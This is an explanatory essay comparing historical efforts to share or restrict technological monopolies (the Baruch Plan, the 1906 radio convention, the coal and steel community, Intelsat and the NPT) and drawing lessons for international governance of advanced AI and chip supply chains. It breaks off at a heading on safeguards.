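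Churchill thought Bohr had come "very near the edge of mortal crimes" by discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens. Roosevelt was more polite, and Bohr left believing he had made an impression, but Roosevelt had begun to wonder whether Bohr was a security risk. One advantage of Bohr's proposal over the plans made after the war was that no country would have had to give up its bombs first, because none had any yet.

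In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, made a more practical case. They expected the American and British lead to last three or four years at most, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb programme. Scientists everywhere knew the basic physics, and the United States could not control the world's uranium supply. Bush and Conant thought too much secrecy would push the Soviet Union into a race. They therefore wanted to share the science, keep the manufacturing and military details secret, and have an international body inspect every country's work.

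General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, usually put the lead at twenty years. He thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and, above all, the high-grade uranium to build a bomb. An American-led trust was secretly buying up the world's supply, and in December 1945 Groves claimed it controlled 97% of output. Because the purchases were secret, few people could challenge his estimate, and secrecy rules kept Bush and Conant from arguing their side. President Harry Truman believed Groves. Bush and Conant turned out to be right, since the Soviet test came four years after the first American one. But policy in 1946 rested largely on Groves's figure, and a government that expects a twenty-year lead has far less reason to bargain than one that expects a four-year lead.

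After Hiroshima, the cabinet quickly took up the scientists' idea of international control. In September 1945 Henry Stimson, the retiring Secretary of War, proposed a simple covenant under which the Soviet Union would not build a bomb, and the West would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy and promise not to use its own bomb. His memorandum included no inspections or penalties, and some of his colleagues thought he wanted to hand over the bomb itself. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, had been more hawkish, but he came to favor cooperation once he saw that having the bomb was not making Soviet diplomats easier to deal with.

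On 15 November 1945 Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada declared that no single country could keep a monopoly on atomic weapons. In December the American, Soviet and British foreign ministers agreed to set up a United Nations commission on the subject, and the General Assembly created it in January 1946.

### Why inspection alone would fail

The United States now needed a plan to put before the commission. A committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, gave the work to five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency, and three of the others were business executives. The fifth, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, had directed the Los Alamos laboratory. He taught the others the science and wrote much of their report, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

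Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, report that they first looked for a workable inspection system and unanimously gave up. The obvious treaty would have let each country run its own atomic industry, had each promise not to make bombs, and sent inspectors to check. But peaceful and military work shared most of their steps. The same mine, refinery and reactor could supply a power station or a bomb, so inspectors would have to work out what the owners meant to do with the product. They would need to watch every stage on every route to a bomb and know as much about each plant as the people who ran it. A single plant of one type used to separate bomb material from ordinary uranium would need about 300 inspectors.

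The consultants thought the human problems were even worse. Able scientists would not want to spend their careers auditing accounts and looking for bad faith. Hundreds of foreigners with special privileges, questioning officials and tracking where scientists worked, would be as unwelcome in the United States as anywhere else. An agency that only policed would also fall behind the science, and its inspectors would not know to look for new kinds of factories. Each country would suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat too. In game theory this is a trust dilemma, and the treaty would have made it worse by leaving every party with the means to race.

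### What the international authority would own

Barnard and colleagues proposed to take the dangerous work away from countries. An Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations would own or lease all the world's useful deposits of uranium and thorium, a metal that can also yield bomb material. It would run the mines, refineries and separation plants, and the reactors that make plutonium. Only the Authority would research atomic explosives, so that nobody could surprise it with a new kind of bomb. Under licence, countries and companies could do everything else, such as using radioactive materials in medicine, running small research reactors and generating power with fuel leased from the Authority.

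This made the inspectors' job much easier. Because only the Authority could mine uranium, a mine that anyone else opened would be a violation, whatever its owner intended. The consultants called such a mine a "red light" that needed no further proof. A country might still hide one step, but they thought it could not hide every step from mine to bomb. If the Authority suspected secret work in a place it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to the International Court, which could ask the country to let inspectors in.

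The consultants also planned for the possibility that the scheme would collapse. No United Nations guard could stop a government from seizing a plant on its own soil, so the Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles around the world. If one country seized those on its territory, others would have similar ones on theirs. The consultants admitted that, as things stood, other countries could rely only on America's peaceful intentions or on secret bomb projects of their own. Once the plan was complete, the Authority would run atomic plants in several of those countries, so the United States was offering to end its monopoly on facilities as well as weapons.

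The consultants wrongly assumed that the Authority could "denature" fuel by mixing in another form of the same element, which would spoil it for bombs but leave it usable for power. They said that a country could reverse this, but only with great effort and skill. Other scientists and Groves attacked the idea as soon as the report came out, and later experience did not support it. If denaturing fails, many of the power reactors that the plan left in national hands should be classed as dangerous. The plan also assumed that uranium was scarce, but *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) notes that by the 1950s prospectors had found so much that controlling every mine was no longer realistic.

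The report also left open when the United States would stop making bombs. The consultants wrote that the timing of each step "may be decisive for the acceptability of the international controls", and left the timing to the negotiators. Acheson's committee, which included Groves, stressed that the plan did not require the United States to stop at the outset. It also estimated that the first disclosures of American knowledge might save as much as a year for a country able to build a bomb in five years.

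### What Baruch changed and what Gromyko offered

Truman gave the negotiations to Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, largely because Congress and conservatives would accept him. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants, and he changed their plan before presenting it to the United Nations commission on 14 June 1946. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), keeps the Authority but leaves more of the atomic industry to private companies.

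Baruch's most conspicuous addition was a demand for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators, which Carnegie Endowment (2005) describes as going well beyond what Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended. Under the United Nations Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto a penalty. Baruch wanted no veto in atomic matters, because a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months. Delegates applauded the speech, but Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that many privately thought the veto clause "unrealistic".

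The clause also had little practical use. Acheson and others pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the real penalty would be war, and other countries could go to war without a vote. But Baruch had told the American public that the clause on the veto was essential, which made it hard for him to drop it.

Baruch also settled when the United States would give up its bombs, which the consultants had left open. It would stop making them and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working and the punishments were in place. On 19 June Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed nearly the reverse. All parties would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws. One committee would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would oversee compliance,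 both under a Security Council in which the veto still applied.

| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| **First step** | The Authority surveys uranium and thorium everywhere, including the Soviet Union | The United States destroys its bombs within three months |
| **Later steps** | The Authority takes over mines and plants, and the United States releases more information | Committees exchange information and oversee compliance |
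| **Last step** | The United States stops making bombs and disposes of its stock | None fixed |
| **If the deal collapses halfway** | The United States has its bombs and a map of Soviet uranium | The Soviet Union has its secrecy and its bomb project, and the United States has plants but no bombs |

Each government wanted the other to take the greater risk first. Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, wrote to Truman in July 1946 that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play: American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The United States had bombs, working plants, long-range bombers and bases around the world. Wallace wrote that it was asking the Soviet Union to show both its cards before deciding whether to go on with the game. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since the United States could walk away early having given up very little.

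Bush had proposed this order before Baruch did. In his November 1945 plan, countries would share basic science first, then accept inspections, and the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses last. It is hard to see which order both sides could have accepted. Once inspections had shown a rival where its mines and laboratories were, the Soviet Union could never take that information back, whereas the United States could rebuild its bombs if it kept the plants and the knowledge. But the United States was rapidly sending its soldiers home and believed that Soviet troops threatened Europe, according to OSTI, an information office of the US Department of Energy. Destroying the bombs first would have removed the weapons American planners were counting on to hold those troops back.

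Smaller steps might have reduced the risk to each side, but they would not have removed the transparency-security trade-off. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have revealed exactly where to bomb. Soviet leaders had reason to fear this, because several American generals and some newspaper columnists favoured a preventive war. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot called for an ultimatum requiring the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities bombed.

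### Congress closes the door on Britain

While Baruch was offering to share atomic knowledge internationally, Congress was making it a crime to disclose it. Senator Brien McMahon had introduced a bill in December 1945 to put atomic energy under a civilian commission, and the first version was permissive about scientific research. In February 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and Groves told senators that a British physicist had passed on information about the bomb project. Conservatives in Congress then toughened the bill. The section called "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information", and it made all information about designing and making atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it.

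The House passed the McMahon Act by 265 votes to 79, and Truman signed it on 1 August 1946, seven weeks after Baruch's speech. The act made no exception for Britain or Canada, although both had contributed to the wartime project and Britain held written agreements on sharing. Roosevelt had made these agreements without the Senate's consent, and the American copy of one of them was lost among his papers. McMahon later told Churchill that the act would never have passed if Congress had known of the main agreement.

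A treaty could have overridden the act, so the act did not formally contradict the offer. But the plan would eventually have left the United States with no atomic secrets, and the act showed how far Congress was from accepting that. This gave reason to doubt the American offer, since legislators who would not trust Britain with the technology might not agree to share it with the Soviet Union. The act also did not stop Britain, which built its own bomb without access to American work and tested it in October 1952. Full cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had shown that it could build nuclear weapons without American help.

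### Seven bombs

At the end of 1946 the United States had about seven atomic bombs. Hardly anyone knew this. That January, a military planning committee had drawn up an attack on 17 Soviet cities that would use 98 bombs, with another 98 in reserve. The airfields the bombers were to take off from had no equipment for loading atomic weapons. When Lilienthal told Truman in 1947 how few bombs there were, the president was visibly shocked.

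The American monopoly on the bomb did not allow the United States to dominate anyone. The bomb frightened the Soviet Union into building its own, and the United States had too few bombs to stop it. Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why the United States did not launch a preventive strike. It had little idea where the Soviet plants were, the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe in response, and the American public was tired of war. Confidence in a long lead also made a strike seem unnecessary. Secrecy around the stockpile also affected the talks, because negotiating openly risked revealing how weak the American position was.

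On 30 December 1946 the United Nations commission approved a report that included Baruch's ban on the veto. The vote was ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to the New York Herald Tribune, reproduced in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. Diplomats treated the abstentions as a veto, because the report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. The McMahon Act came into force two days after the vote.

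By the middle of 1947 even Oppenheimer was asking the American delegate to withdraw from the talks, but debate continued into 1948. The Soviet test of August 1949 surprised most American intelligence officers and military planners. The United States responded by developing the hydrogen bomb. The world's stock of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

### Why the offer failed

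The simplest explanation is that Joseph Stalin wanted a bomb and no treaty would have stopped him. He committed fully to the project after Hiroshima, opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil, and did not seem to fear an arms race. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb, and that Stalin had understood that Truman would not give up his. Documents from Stalin's own papers support this. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* finds that Stalin and Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

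There is also good evidence that the Americans were insincere, at least in Baruch's team. Historians largely conclude that Baruch and his associates did not try harder because they preferred no deal, which would leave the United States dominant for decades, to a deal with real concessions. Summerscales reports that Oppenheimer called the plan "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Not all the Americans were insincere, since the consultants believed that their plan could work. Nobody can know what Truman would have done if Stalin had accepted the plan.

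Mistrust was growing for reasons that had little to do with the bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union were quarrelling over Poland, Germany, Iran and Turkey, and the spy scandal turned American opinion against sharing anything. Soviet diplomats complained that the majority's plan would create "an international trust dominated by the United States", according to a document held by the National Library of New Zealand. They had a point, because the United States could usually count on a majority in the United Nations, and without the veto that majority could have voted to punish the Soviets.

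The plan's design only partly explains its failure. A better negotiator could have dropped the fight over the veto and asked less of the Soviet Union at the start. But any version would have faced the trade-off between transparency and security, and Stalin's determination to get the bomb makes it doubtful that a fairer sequence of steps would have been enough.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had so many causes that removing one would not have saved the plan. They doubt that clearer and better-informed policymaking would have made the difference. Success would have required a very different history, such as one in which Stalin died in the autumn of 1945, or the two powers were equal in both atomic and conventional arms, or leaders worried far more about events beyond the next decade. There is less evidence from the Soviet side than from the American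 side, and they warn against drawing much from a single outcome. Their conclusion is about 1946 and applies less to whether Bohr could have succeeded in 1944, before there was a stockpile to argue over.

Zaidi and Dafoe find it surprising how far the idea got. Fear of the bomb, at the end of a catastrophic war, turned a proposal that would normally have seemed naive into official American policy within a year. Some of its supporters were idealists. Others hoped to please the public or to blame its failure on the Soviet Union, and they dropped the cause as soon as it became inconvenient. Zaidi and Dafoe think their support is still worth having, because such people often hold the powerful posts, but that advocates should expect to lose it.

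They also argue that technical experts can shape a plan, as Oppenheimer did, yet lose control of it if they lack political allies. Truman called Oppenheimer a "cry-baby scientist" after their first meeting, and the scientists had no effective response when Truman appointed Baruch. Secrecy did harm throughout by giving Groves power over the debate, hiding his mistake about Soviet uranium, and leaving officers to plan a war with bombs that did not exist.

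### How AI differs from the bomb

Zaidi and Dafoe list ways in which nuclear technology is a poor guide to AI. Most of them suggest that AI would be harder to control.

| | Nuclear technology in the 1940s | AI, according to Zaidi and Dafoe |
|---|---|---|
| **Developers** | Governments | Mainly private companies |
| **Openness** | Closely guarded, though the basic science was public | Widely held, international and public |
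| **Economic use** | Unclear, with few sites | Already large, in many industries |
| **Barriers to entry** | High | Lower |
| **Danger** | Easy to understand | Subtle, and can seem fantastic |
| **Accidents** | Easier to manage | Harder, because the system itself adapts |
| **Verification** | Others can detect tests and missiles, and control supplies with little disruption | Harder |
| **Value of having more** | Levels off once a state can retaliate after any attack | No obvious limit |

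In 1946 the world had just been through a catastrophic war and had seen what the bomb did to two cities, whereas AI may do nothing so visible before governments have to decide. Other differences favour an agreement on AI. The great powers now know more about each other, and Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that these powers' interests conflicted less than those of Truman and Stalin.

The entry on barriers has become less accurate since then. Anyone can use AI, but only a few companies in two countries have enough chips to train the most capable models. Chips could therefore play a role similar to the one the consultants gave uranium, as the one ingredient nobody can do without. But uranium had little commercial use in 1946, so an international authority could have taken over every mine without much disturbing the world economy, while an authority that took over every advanced chip would be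 running a large part of that economy. A stolen model is also easier to hide than a stolen bomb, and the thief can copy it.

The last row of the table matters most for the fear of a monopoly. After 1949 the Soviet Union needed only enough bombs to retaliate, not as many as the United States had, to be safe from domination, and it could reach that point years late. This is why the failure of 1946 led to a dangerous arms race and not to American rule over everyone else. If the value of better AI does not level off as the value of more bombs did, a state that arrives late may get no protection from matching what the leader had a few years earlier.

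## How other states have opened up a monopoly: radio, steel and satellites

In 1946 the Soviet Union could offer the United States little except to stop work on a bomb that Stalin was determined to have. Countries that were behind have done better when the leading country needed something from them. Fear that one country would dominate a technology or industry led to treaties that worked on ship radio in 1906, coal and steel in 1951, and communications satellites in 1964 and 1971.

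### The company that would not answer

Around 1900 the leading radio company was British and largely owned by the circle of its Italian founder, Guglielmo Marconi. Radio then meant Morse code, used mainly to communicate with ships at sea. Marconi's operators refused to exchange messages with anyone who used a rival's equipment. Balbi's *How Marconi Shaped the Italian Wireless Policy* describes how the German emperor's brother sailed home from the United States on a ship with German apparatus that could not contact either side of the Atlantic, because operators at the Marconi stations refused to exchange messages with it. Each station Marconi added gave shipowners more reason to buy his sets. Britain already dominated undersea cables, and the United States, France and Germany suspected it of trying to do the same with radio.

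Germany, whose companies made radio sets that competed with Marconi's, called a conference in Berlin in August 1903. According to the minutes, *Preliminary Conference at Berlin on Wireless Telegraphy* (Neilson, 1904), the German chairman wanted "to prevent the creation of a monopoly in favour of a single system". Countries outside the monopoly had leverage mainly because Marconi wanted stations on their coasts. The German draft would have shut out any company that refused messages from rival sets, even if it did so only in countries outside the treaty. Seven of the nine delegations agreed that coast stations should accept messages from every ship, whatever its equipment. Britain and Italy attached reservations instead of signing.

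Britain said its difficulty was legal. The Post Office had no power over messages to ships beyond territorial waters, so the government would have needed a new law, and it expected trouble in Parliament if that law hurt a company that had built its service under the old one. Italy had a contract with Marconi that gave its government free use of his patents. In return, the government's commercial stations could communicate only with other Marconi stations for 14 years from February 1903. Luigi Solari, a naval officer and Italian delegate, argued that the world should adopt a single system for the time being. Balbi found that the Marconi Company was paying Solari from 1903.

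By the time 27 delegations met in Berlin in October 1906, Britain had changed its position. Parliament had passed the law in 1904, and the Marconi Company had agreed with the Post Office to accept messages from other systems if Britain joined a treaty. Marconi's defenders still said that mixing systems would cause chaos. The American delegates replied that their navy was using eight systems together (Tower, 1906, *Ambassador Tower to the Secretary of State*). *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) also quotes an American admiral's complaint that a Marconi station had jammed a storm-damaged government ship as it tried to get a message through.

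Article 3 of the 1906 convention required coast stations and ships to exchange messages whatever system each used. Britain and Italy accepted this with several exceptions:

- A government could exempt some of its coast stations, provided it opened others in the same area that would serve everyone.
- The duty of ships to answer other ships went into a separate agreement, which 21 delegations signed and Britain and Italy did not.
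- Italy could put off ratification until its contracts with Marconi ran out or he agreed to change them.
- Naval and military stations had only to answer distress calls and avoid interfering with others.

Britain also tried to add a surcharge for messages between different systems, which would have made other countries help compensate Marconi, but the conference voted it down.

### Why Britain gave up its lead

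Many British politicians thought the government had given away an advantage for nothing. Edward Sassoon, who led the opposition to the treaty, told Parliament that Britain owned more radio stations than the rest of the world combined (Hansard, 1907). In December 1906, Andrew Bonar Law, a future prime minister, had asked whether Germany would have given up such a lead in a treaty.

The minister responsible, Sydney Buxton, replied in Hansard (1906) that the other countries would go ahead without Britain. If their ships could not use British stations, Germany, France and the Netherlands would build more of their own, which would interfere with the British stations and be outside Britain's control in a war. British ships with other makers' sets were already at a disadvantage. "By going into it at the first we secured our own terms," he said. One of those terms removed a clause that would have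 made every member boycott any system that broke the rules.

Alfred Deakin, the Australian prime minister, was not convinced. At a 1907 conference in London, he suggested that the treaty would have collapsed if Britain had walked out, according to a record held by the National Library of New Zealand. Buxton said it would have gone through anyway, but he was defending his own policy, and nobody tested the claim. The British navy, which had the most to lose, still backed him. Its stations were exempt, and a larger civilian network would give it more stations to take over in an emergency. The government decided to ratify that July.

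The treaty took effect in 1908, but it took years to open up the whole network. The United States had fought hardest for it, yet the Senate did not approve it until 1912. Italian stations could not communicate with French and German ships until Marconi allowed it in February 1911. Ships could still ignore one another until after the *Titanic* sank in April 1912. That June, at a conference in London, Britain, Italy and Japan accepted that ships must answer each other whatever their equipment, Press Association's *Wireless Telegraphy* reported. Competition also helped to open up the network. Buxton had told Deakin that rival companies were reducing Marconi's hold every month.

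### Coal and steel under one authority

After 1945, Western Europeans feared German industry. The Ruhr valley in West Germany had the largest concentration of coal and steel in Western Europe, and French steelmakers depended on its coke. Steel was also the material armies needed most. Germany had invaded France three times in seventy years, and the French expected that a recovered Ruhr would again give Germany the means to arm.

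France's bargaining power came from the occupation. The Allies capped West German steel production at 11.1 million tonnes a year, and an international authority decided how much Ruhr coal was exported. West Germany wanted both controls removed. The United States increasingly wanted the same, because it needed German industry to help hold off the Soviet Union. France could expect to lose the controls within a few years, even if it got nothing in return.

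On 9 May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed putting France's coal and steel, along with Germany's, under a common authority that other countries could join. Schuman said this would make war between the two "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". The idea came from Jean Monnet, who ran French economic planning. It appealed to West Germany because the authority would bind both countries by the same rules. France and West Germany signed the treaty in April 1951 with Belgium, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands. Britain had refused to accept the principle of a common authority before negotiating, and the six went ahead without it.

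The treaty created the European Coal and Steel Community, run by a High Authority of nine people who could not take instructions from their governments. The Authority did not own any mines or mills, unlike the atomic agency that Oppenheimer and his colleagues had designed in 1946. It could:

- tax coal and steel production, and lend money for new plant;
- demand information from companies, send inspectors and impose fines;
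- block cartels and mergers;
- set production quotas in a crisis, if the governments' council agreed.

Companies and governments could challenge its decisions in a new court. Members also had to drop tariffs and quotas on coal and steel traded among themselves, so French mills could buy Ruhr coke on the same terms as German mills.

American officials did much to bring this about. Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, had urged France to take the lead on Germany. He worried at first that Schuman was proposing a giant cartel, but soon backed the plan. The talks nearly failed when the Korean War raised demand for steel and Washington began pressing for German rearmament, which gave West Germany less reason to make concessions. John McCloy, the American High Commissioner in Germany, pushed the West German government to accept breaking up the big Ruhr companies and their joint coal-selling agency.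 Robert Bowie, an American lawyer on his staff, drafted the treaty's rules against cartels. The United States also kept troops in Germany, which made it much less risky for France to let German industry recover.

The High Authority was weaker in practice than on paper. Ruhr companies began merging again within a few years, and when coal piled up unsold in 1959, the governments refused to let the Authority declare a crisis. Nor did it stop West Germany from joining NATO in 1955 and building an army, though West Germany made separate promises not to produce certain weapons. France and Germany have been at peace ever since, but the Soviet threat and American protection probably explain as much of that as the treaty does. The Community did make each country's heavy industry visible to the other and get both used to common institutions, which later grew into the European Union.

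### Satellites and the other end of the call

By the early 1960s the United States could put communications satellites into orbit and none of its allies could. In August 1962 Congress passed an act, reprinted by COMSAT (1978), that made it American policy to build a satellite system with other countries. The act also set up Comsat, a private company that would represent the United States in that system.

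A satellite over the Atlantic is of little use without a ground station in Europe to connect to. In most European countries, a state agency ran the telephone service and could decide whether to build a ground station and whether to send its calls by satellite or through undersea cables it partly owned. These governments could also help pay for the system. In 1963 they formed a joint negotiating body so that the Americans could not deal with them one at a time.

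They could not prevent American control at the start, but insisted that it be temporary. The interim agreement took effect on 20 August 1964, according to the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). It set up the consortium later called Intelsat, with Comsat as its manager, and provided for talks on permanent terms within about five years.

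Each member's votes were proportional to its investment. Comsat, the American member, had 61%, the Western European members together had 30.5%, and Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5%. Countries that joined later could take no more than 17% between them, with every founder giving up the same proportion of its share. Comsat's share could therefore never fall below 50.6% (61% × 0.83). An important decision needed 12.5 percentage points more than Comsat's own votes. At first the Europeans could hold up a decision by voting together, because it needed 73.5% and Comsat and the other non-European members had only 69.5%. Once newcomers had taken their full 17%, a decision would need about 63%, which Comsat could reach without any European votes.

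The talks on permanent terms opened in Washington in 1969. The interim rules would continue until members agreed on new ones, so the United States could have stalled. But it wanted one worldwide system, and the Europeans could threaten to put their traffic on regional satellites instead. The Europeans also wanted a larger share of the manufacturing contracts, which had gone mainly to American companies. Poorer countries had less to bargain with. *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) records Kuwait's objection that if shares depended on use, fewer than ten countries would control over two-thirds of them. The permanent terms still based shares on use. They gave countries like Kuwait an assembly in which every state had one vote, but its powers were mostly advisory.

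The permanent agreement took effect on 12 February 1973 (United Nations Treaty Series, *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*, 1981).

| | Interim agreement (1964) | Permanent agreement (1973) |
|---|---|---|
| **American share of votes** | 61% at first, never below 50.6% | No more than 40% |
| **Basis for shares** | Forecasts of telephone traffic | Actual use of the satellites |
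| **Passing an important decision** | 12.5 points more than Comsat's own share | Two-thirds of the votes from at least four governors, or all governors but three |
| **American veto** | Yes | Only with three other governors |
| **Manager** | Comsat | Comsat for six more years, then Intelsat's own staff |

By the mid-1980s the American share had fallen to about a quarter, because other countries were making more of the calls. The United States still got the network it wanted, and its companies kept winning most of the contracts for years. Intelsat opened the American monopoly to America's friends but left out its main rival, the Soviet Union, which never joined the interim system and set up its own, Intersputnik, in 1971.

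### The rocket Europe built for itself

European states had votes in Intelsat but still depended on the United States to launch their satellites. France and West Germany had agreed in 1967 to build a communications satellite called Symphonie, but every attempt to put a satellite into orbit with Europe's own rocket, Europa, failed. The two countries had to ask the United States for a launch. The Americans agreed only on condition that Symphonie remain experimental and not compete with Intelsat for commercial traffic. American rockets launched the two Symphonie satellites on those terms in 1974 and 1975.

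The American position had some basis in the treaty, since members planning a separate international system had to consult Intelsat about the economic harm that system might do. The French concluded that the country that owned the rocket could decide how others used their satellites. France had wanted a European launcher before this dispute, but Symphonie made it easier to persuade the Germans and others. In July 1973 European ministers agreed to develop Ariane, which first flew in December 1979. Four years later an Ariane carried an Intelsat satellite into orbit.

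### What outsiders could withhold from an AI leader

In all three cases the outsiders controlled something the leader wanted, whether coastline, permission to produce steel or the other end of a telephone call. America's allies have similar leverage in AI, because the United States designs the best AI chips but cannot make them alone. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only seller of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and it buys their mirrors from Zeiss in Germany. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory those chips use, and Japanese companies supply many of the chemicals and other machines used in chipmaking.

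Forethought, which would model an AGI project on Intelsat, lists ways these countries could press the United States to share control. They could refuse to supply chips or lithography machines, or threaten to supply China instead. They could keep their citizens from working on American projects and close their markets to American AI. They could also buy up chips and promise to use them only in a joint project, or start a rival programme, an "Airbus for AGI". Forethought admits that such threats look far-fetched today, but thinks governments would behave differently if they believed AGI was close and feared losing all their power to whoever built it. It adds that the threats may not need to be very credible if the allies ask for little. The allies would do better to form a coalition before negotiating with Washington, as the Europeans did in 1963.

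This leverage has serious limits. A ban on new lithography machines would not affect the chips already running in American data centres, and factories could keep using their existing machines, at least until they needed parts or repairs. If AGI were a year away, the ban might come too late. The allies also depend on the United States. ASML's machines contain American light sources, chip designers everywhere use American software, and Washington has already used this dependence to keep ASML's best machines out of China. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan rely on the United States for their defence. The United States would also learn from a real cut-off not to rely on other countries, as the French did from Symphonie. It is already paying for chip factories at home, so the allies, like France in 1950, may have to trade their leverage before they lose it.

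China has a different kind of leverage because it refines most of the world's rare earths, which go into magnets, electronics and weapons. Its limits on exporting them helped bring about a trade truce with the United States in 2025. The truce shows that a rival can win concessions on trade, but a share in AGI would be a much larger concession.

Wider membership also made these systems more valuable. Every new station gave Marconi's customers someone else to talk to, every new country added calls to Intelsat, and a larger steel market helped efficient mills in all six countries. This is only partly true of AI. Developers need foreign researchers, and foreign customers to help pay for their data centres, but a model, unlike a radio, can work without a partner abroad. A country with AGI could use it in its own laboratories, factories and army, and might need foreign customers and researchers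 much less. Outsiders are therefore likely to get better terms before AGI exists than after.

Private contracts could also obstruct a treaty. Italy could not join the radio treaty for years because it had accepted free patents on Marconi's conditions. A government with a long exclusive contract to run its ministries on one company's AI could end up defending that company in treaty talks, as Italy defended Marconi.

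The greatest difference between these technologies and AI is military. Radio, steel and satellites all mattered in war, but none of them let its holder defeat everyone else at once. In the 1906 debate, a member of Parliament repeated a naval officer's view that ten battleships with radio were worth twenty without it. Britain could still sign the Berlin convention because it covered commercial stations and exempted the navy's. An AI treaty could not easily separate the two, because the same models have both civilian and military uses. If it exempted military systems, the leader could keep the capability that outsiders feared.

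## How the holders of a technology keep others out: the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, lets five states keep nuclear weapons and commits every other member never to get them. Unlike the radio and satellite treaties, which gave outsiders a way into a monopoly, the NPT excludes them permanently. Even so, nearly every country has joined it.

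### Why two rivals wanted the same treaty

In the 1950s both superpowers shared nuclear weapons or technology with their allies. The Soviet Union helped China build uranium plants and promised it a sample bomb. The United States stationed nuclear weapons in Europe for NATO forces to use in a war. It also proposed a Multilateral Force, a fleet of missile ships with crews from several NATO countries, including West Germany.

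Both soon had reason to regret this. France tested its own bomb in 1960 and left NATO's military command in 1966. By the time China tested a bomb in October 1964, it had become an open enemy of the Soviet Union. An ally with its own bomb depended less on its protector and could start a war that its protector would have to join.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman built a theory on this experience in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). They argue that the NPT needed both willing members and coercion by the superpowers. Other scholars had described it either as a grand bargain, which most states joined because they preferred a world with few nuclear powers, or as a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else. In Coe and Vaynman's account, a bargain alone would have failed because a few states wanted the bomb whatever others did, and if they got it, their neighbours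 would want it too. Forcing every state to comply would have been too great a burden for the superpowers. But if most states complied willingly, the superpowers had to coerce only a few, and the expectation that they would do so kept the others in the treaty.

The United States and the Soviet Union had to work together to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, because a superpower that restrained its own allies while its rival armed others would have weakened only its own side. In August 1977, Soviet officials told Washington that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert. American satellite images confirmed this, and Western governments pressed South Africa not to test. The United States also pressed South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s to stop work towards a bomb.

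The historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts part of Coe and Vaynman's account. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), he argues that the Soviet Union worried mainly about West Germany, not China, and that the United States changed course because Soviet missiles could now reach it, which made sharing weapons with allies very dangerous when it had been fairly safe before. The negotiations fit Nuti's view of Soviet motives, since Moscow would not accept a treaty that allowed the Multilateral Force. Washington let that plan die, and in August 1967 the two governments presented identical drafts. Nuti disputes only why the collusion began, so Coe and Vaynman could still be right about how it worked.

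### The bargain, article by article

These are the treaty's main provisions. Its text is on the United Nations disarmament office (UNODA) page *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*.

| Article | Applies to | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| **I** | The five nuclear-weapon states | They may not give anyone nuclear weapons or control over them, or help other states make them |
| **II** | All other members | They may not accept, make or seek nuclear weapons |
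| **III** | All other members, and anyone exporting to them | They must put all their nuclear material under international inspection, and exporters may supply only material that inspectors will cover |
| **IV** | All members | They may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and those able to share equipment and knowledge must help the others |
| **VI** | All members | They must negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament |
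| **X** | All members | They may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten their supreme interests |

The treaty's five nuclear-weapon states are the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They qualify because they exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and a state that tested later cannot join as a nuclear power. An amendment needs the consent of all five, so each can veto any change to their privileges.

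The duties also differ in precision. A country that builds a bomb has plainly broken Article II, and Article III requires inspections to look for signs of one. Article VI has no deadline, numerical targets or inspections, and a government can negotiate in good faith for decades without dismantling any weapons.

Many countries had another reason to sign, which the treaty does not mention. West Germany, Japan and others relied on an American promise to defend them, if necessary with nuclear weapons. American bombs could stay in West Germany under the treaty because the United States kept control of them.

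### How safeguards work

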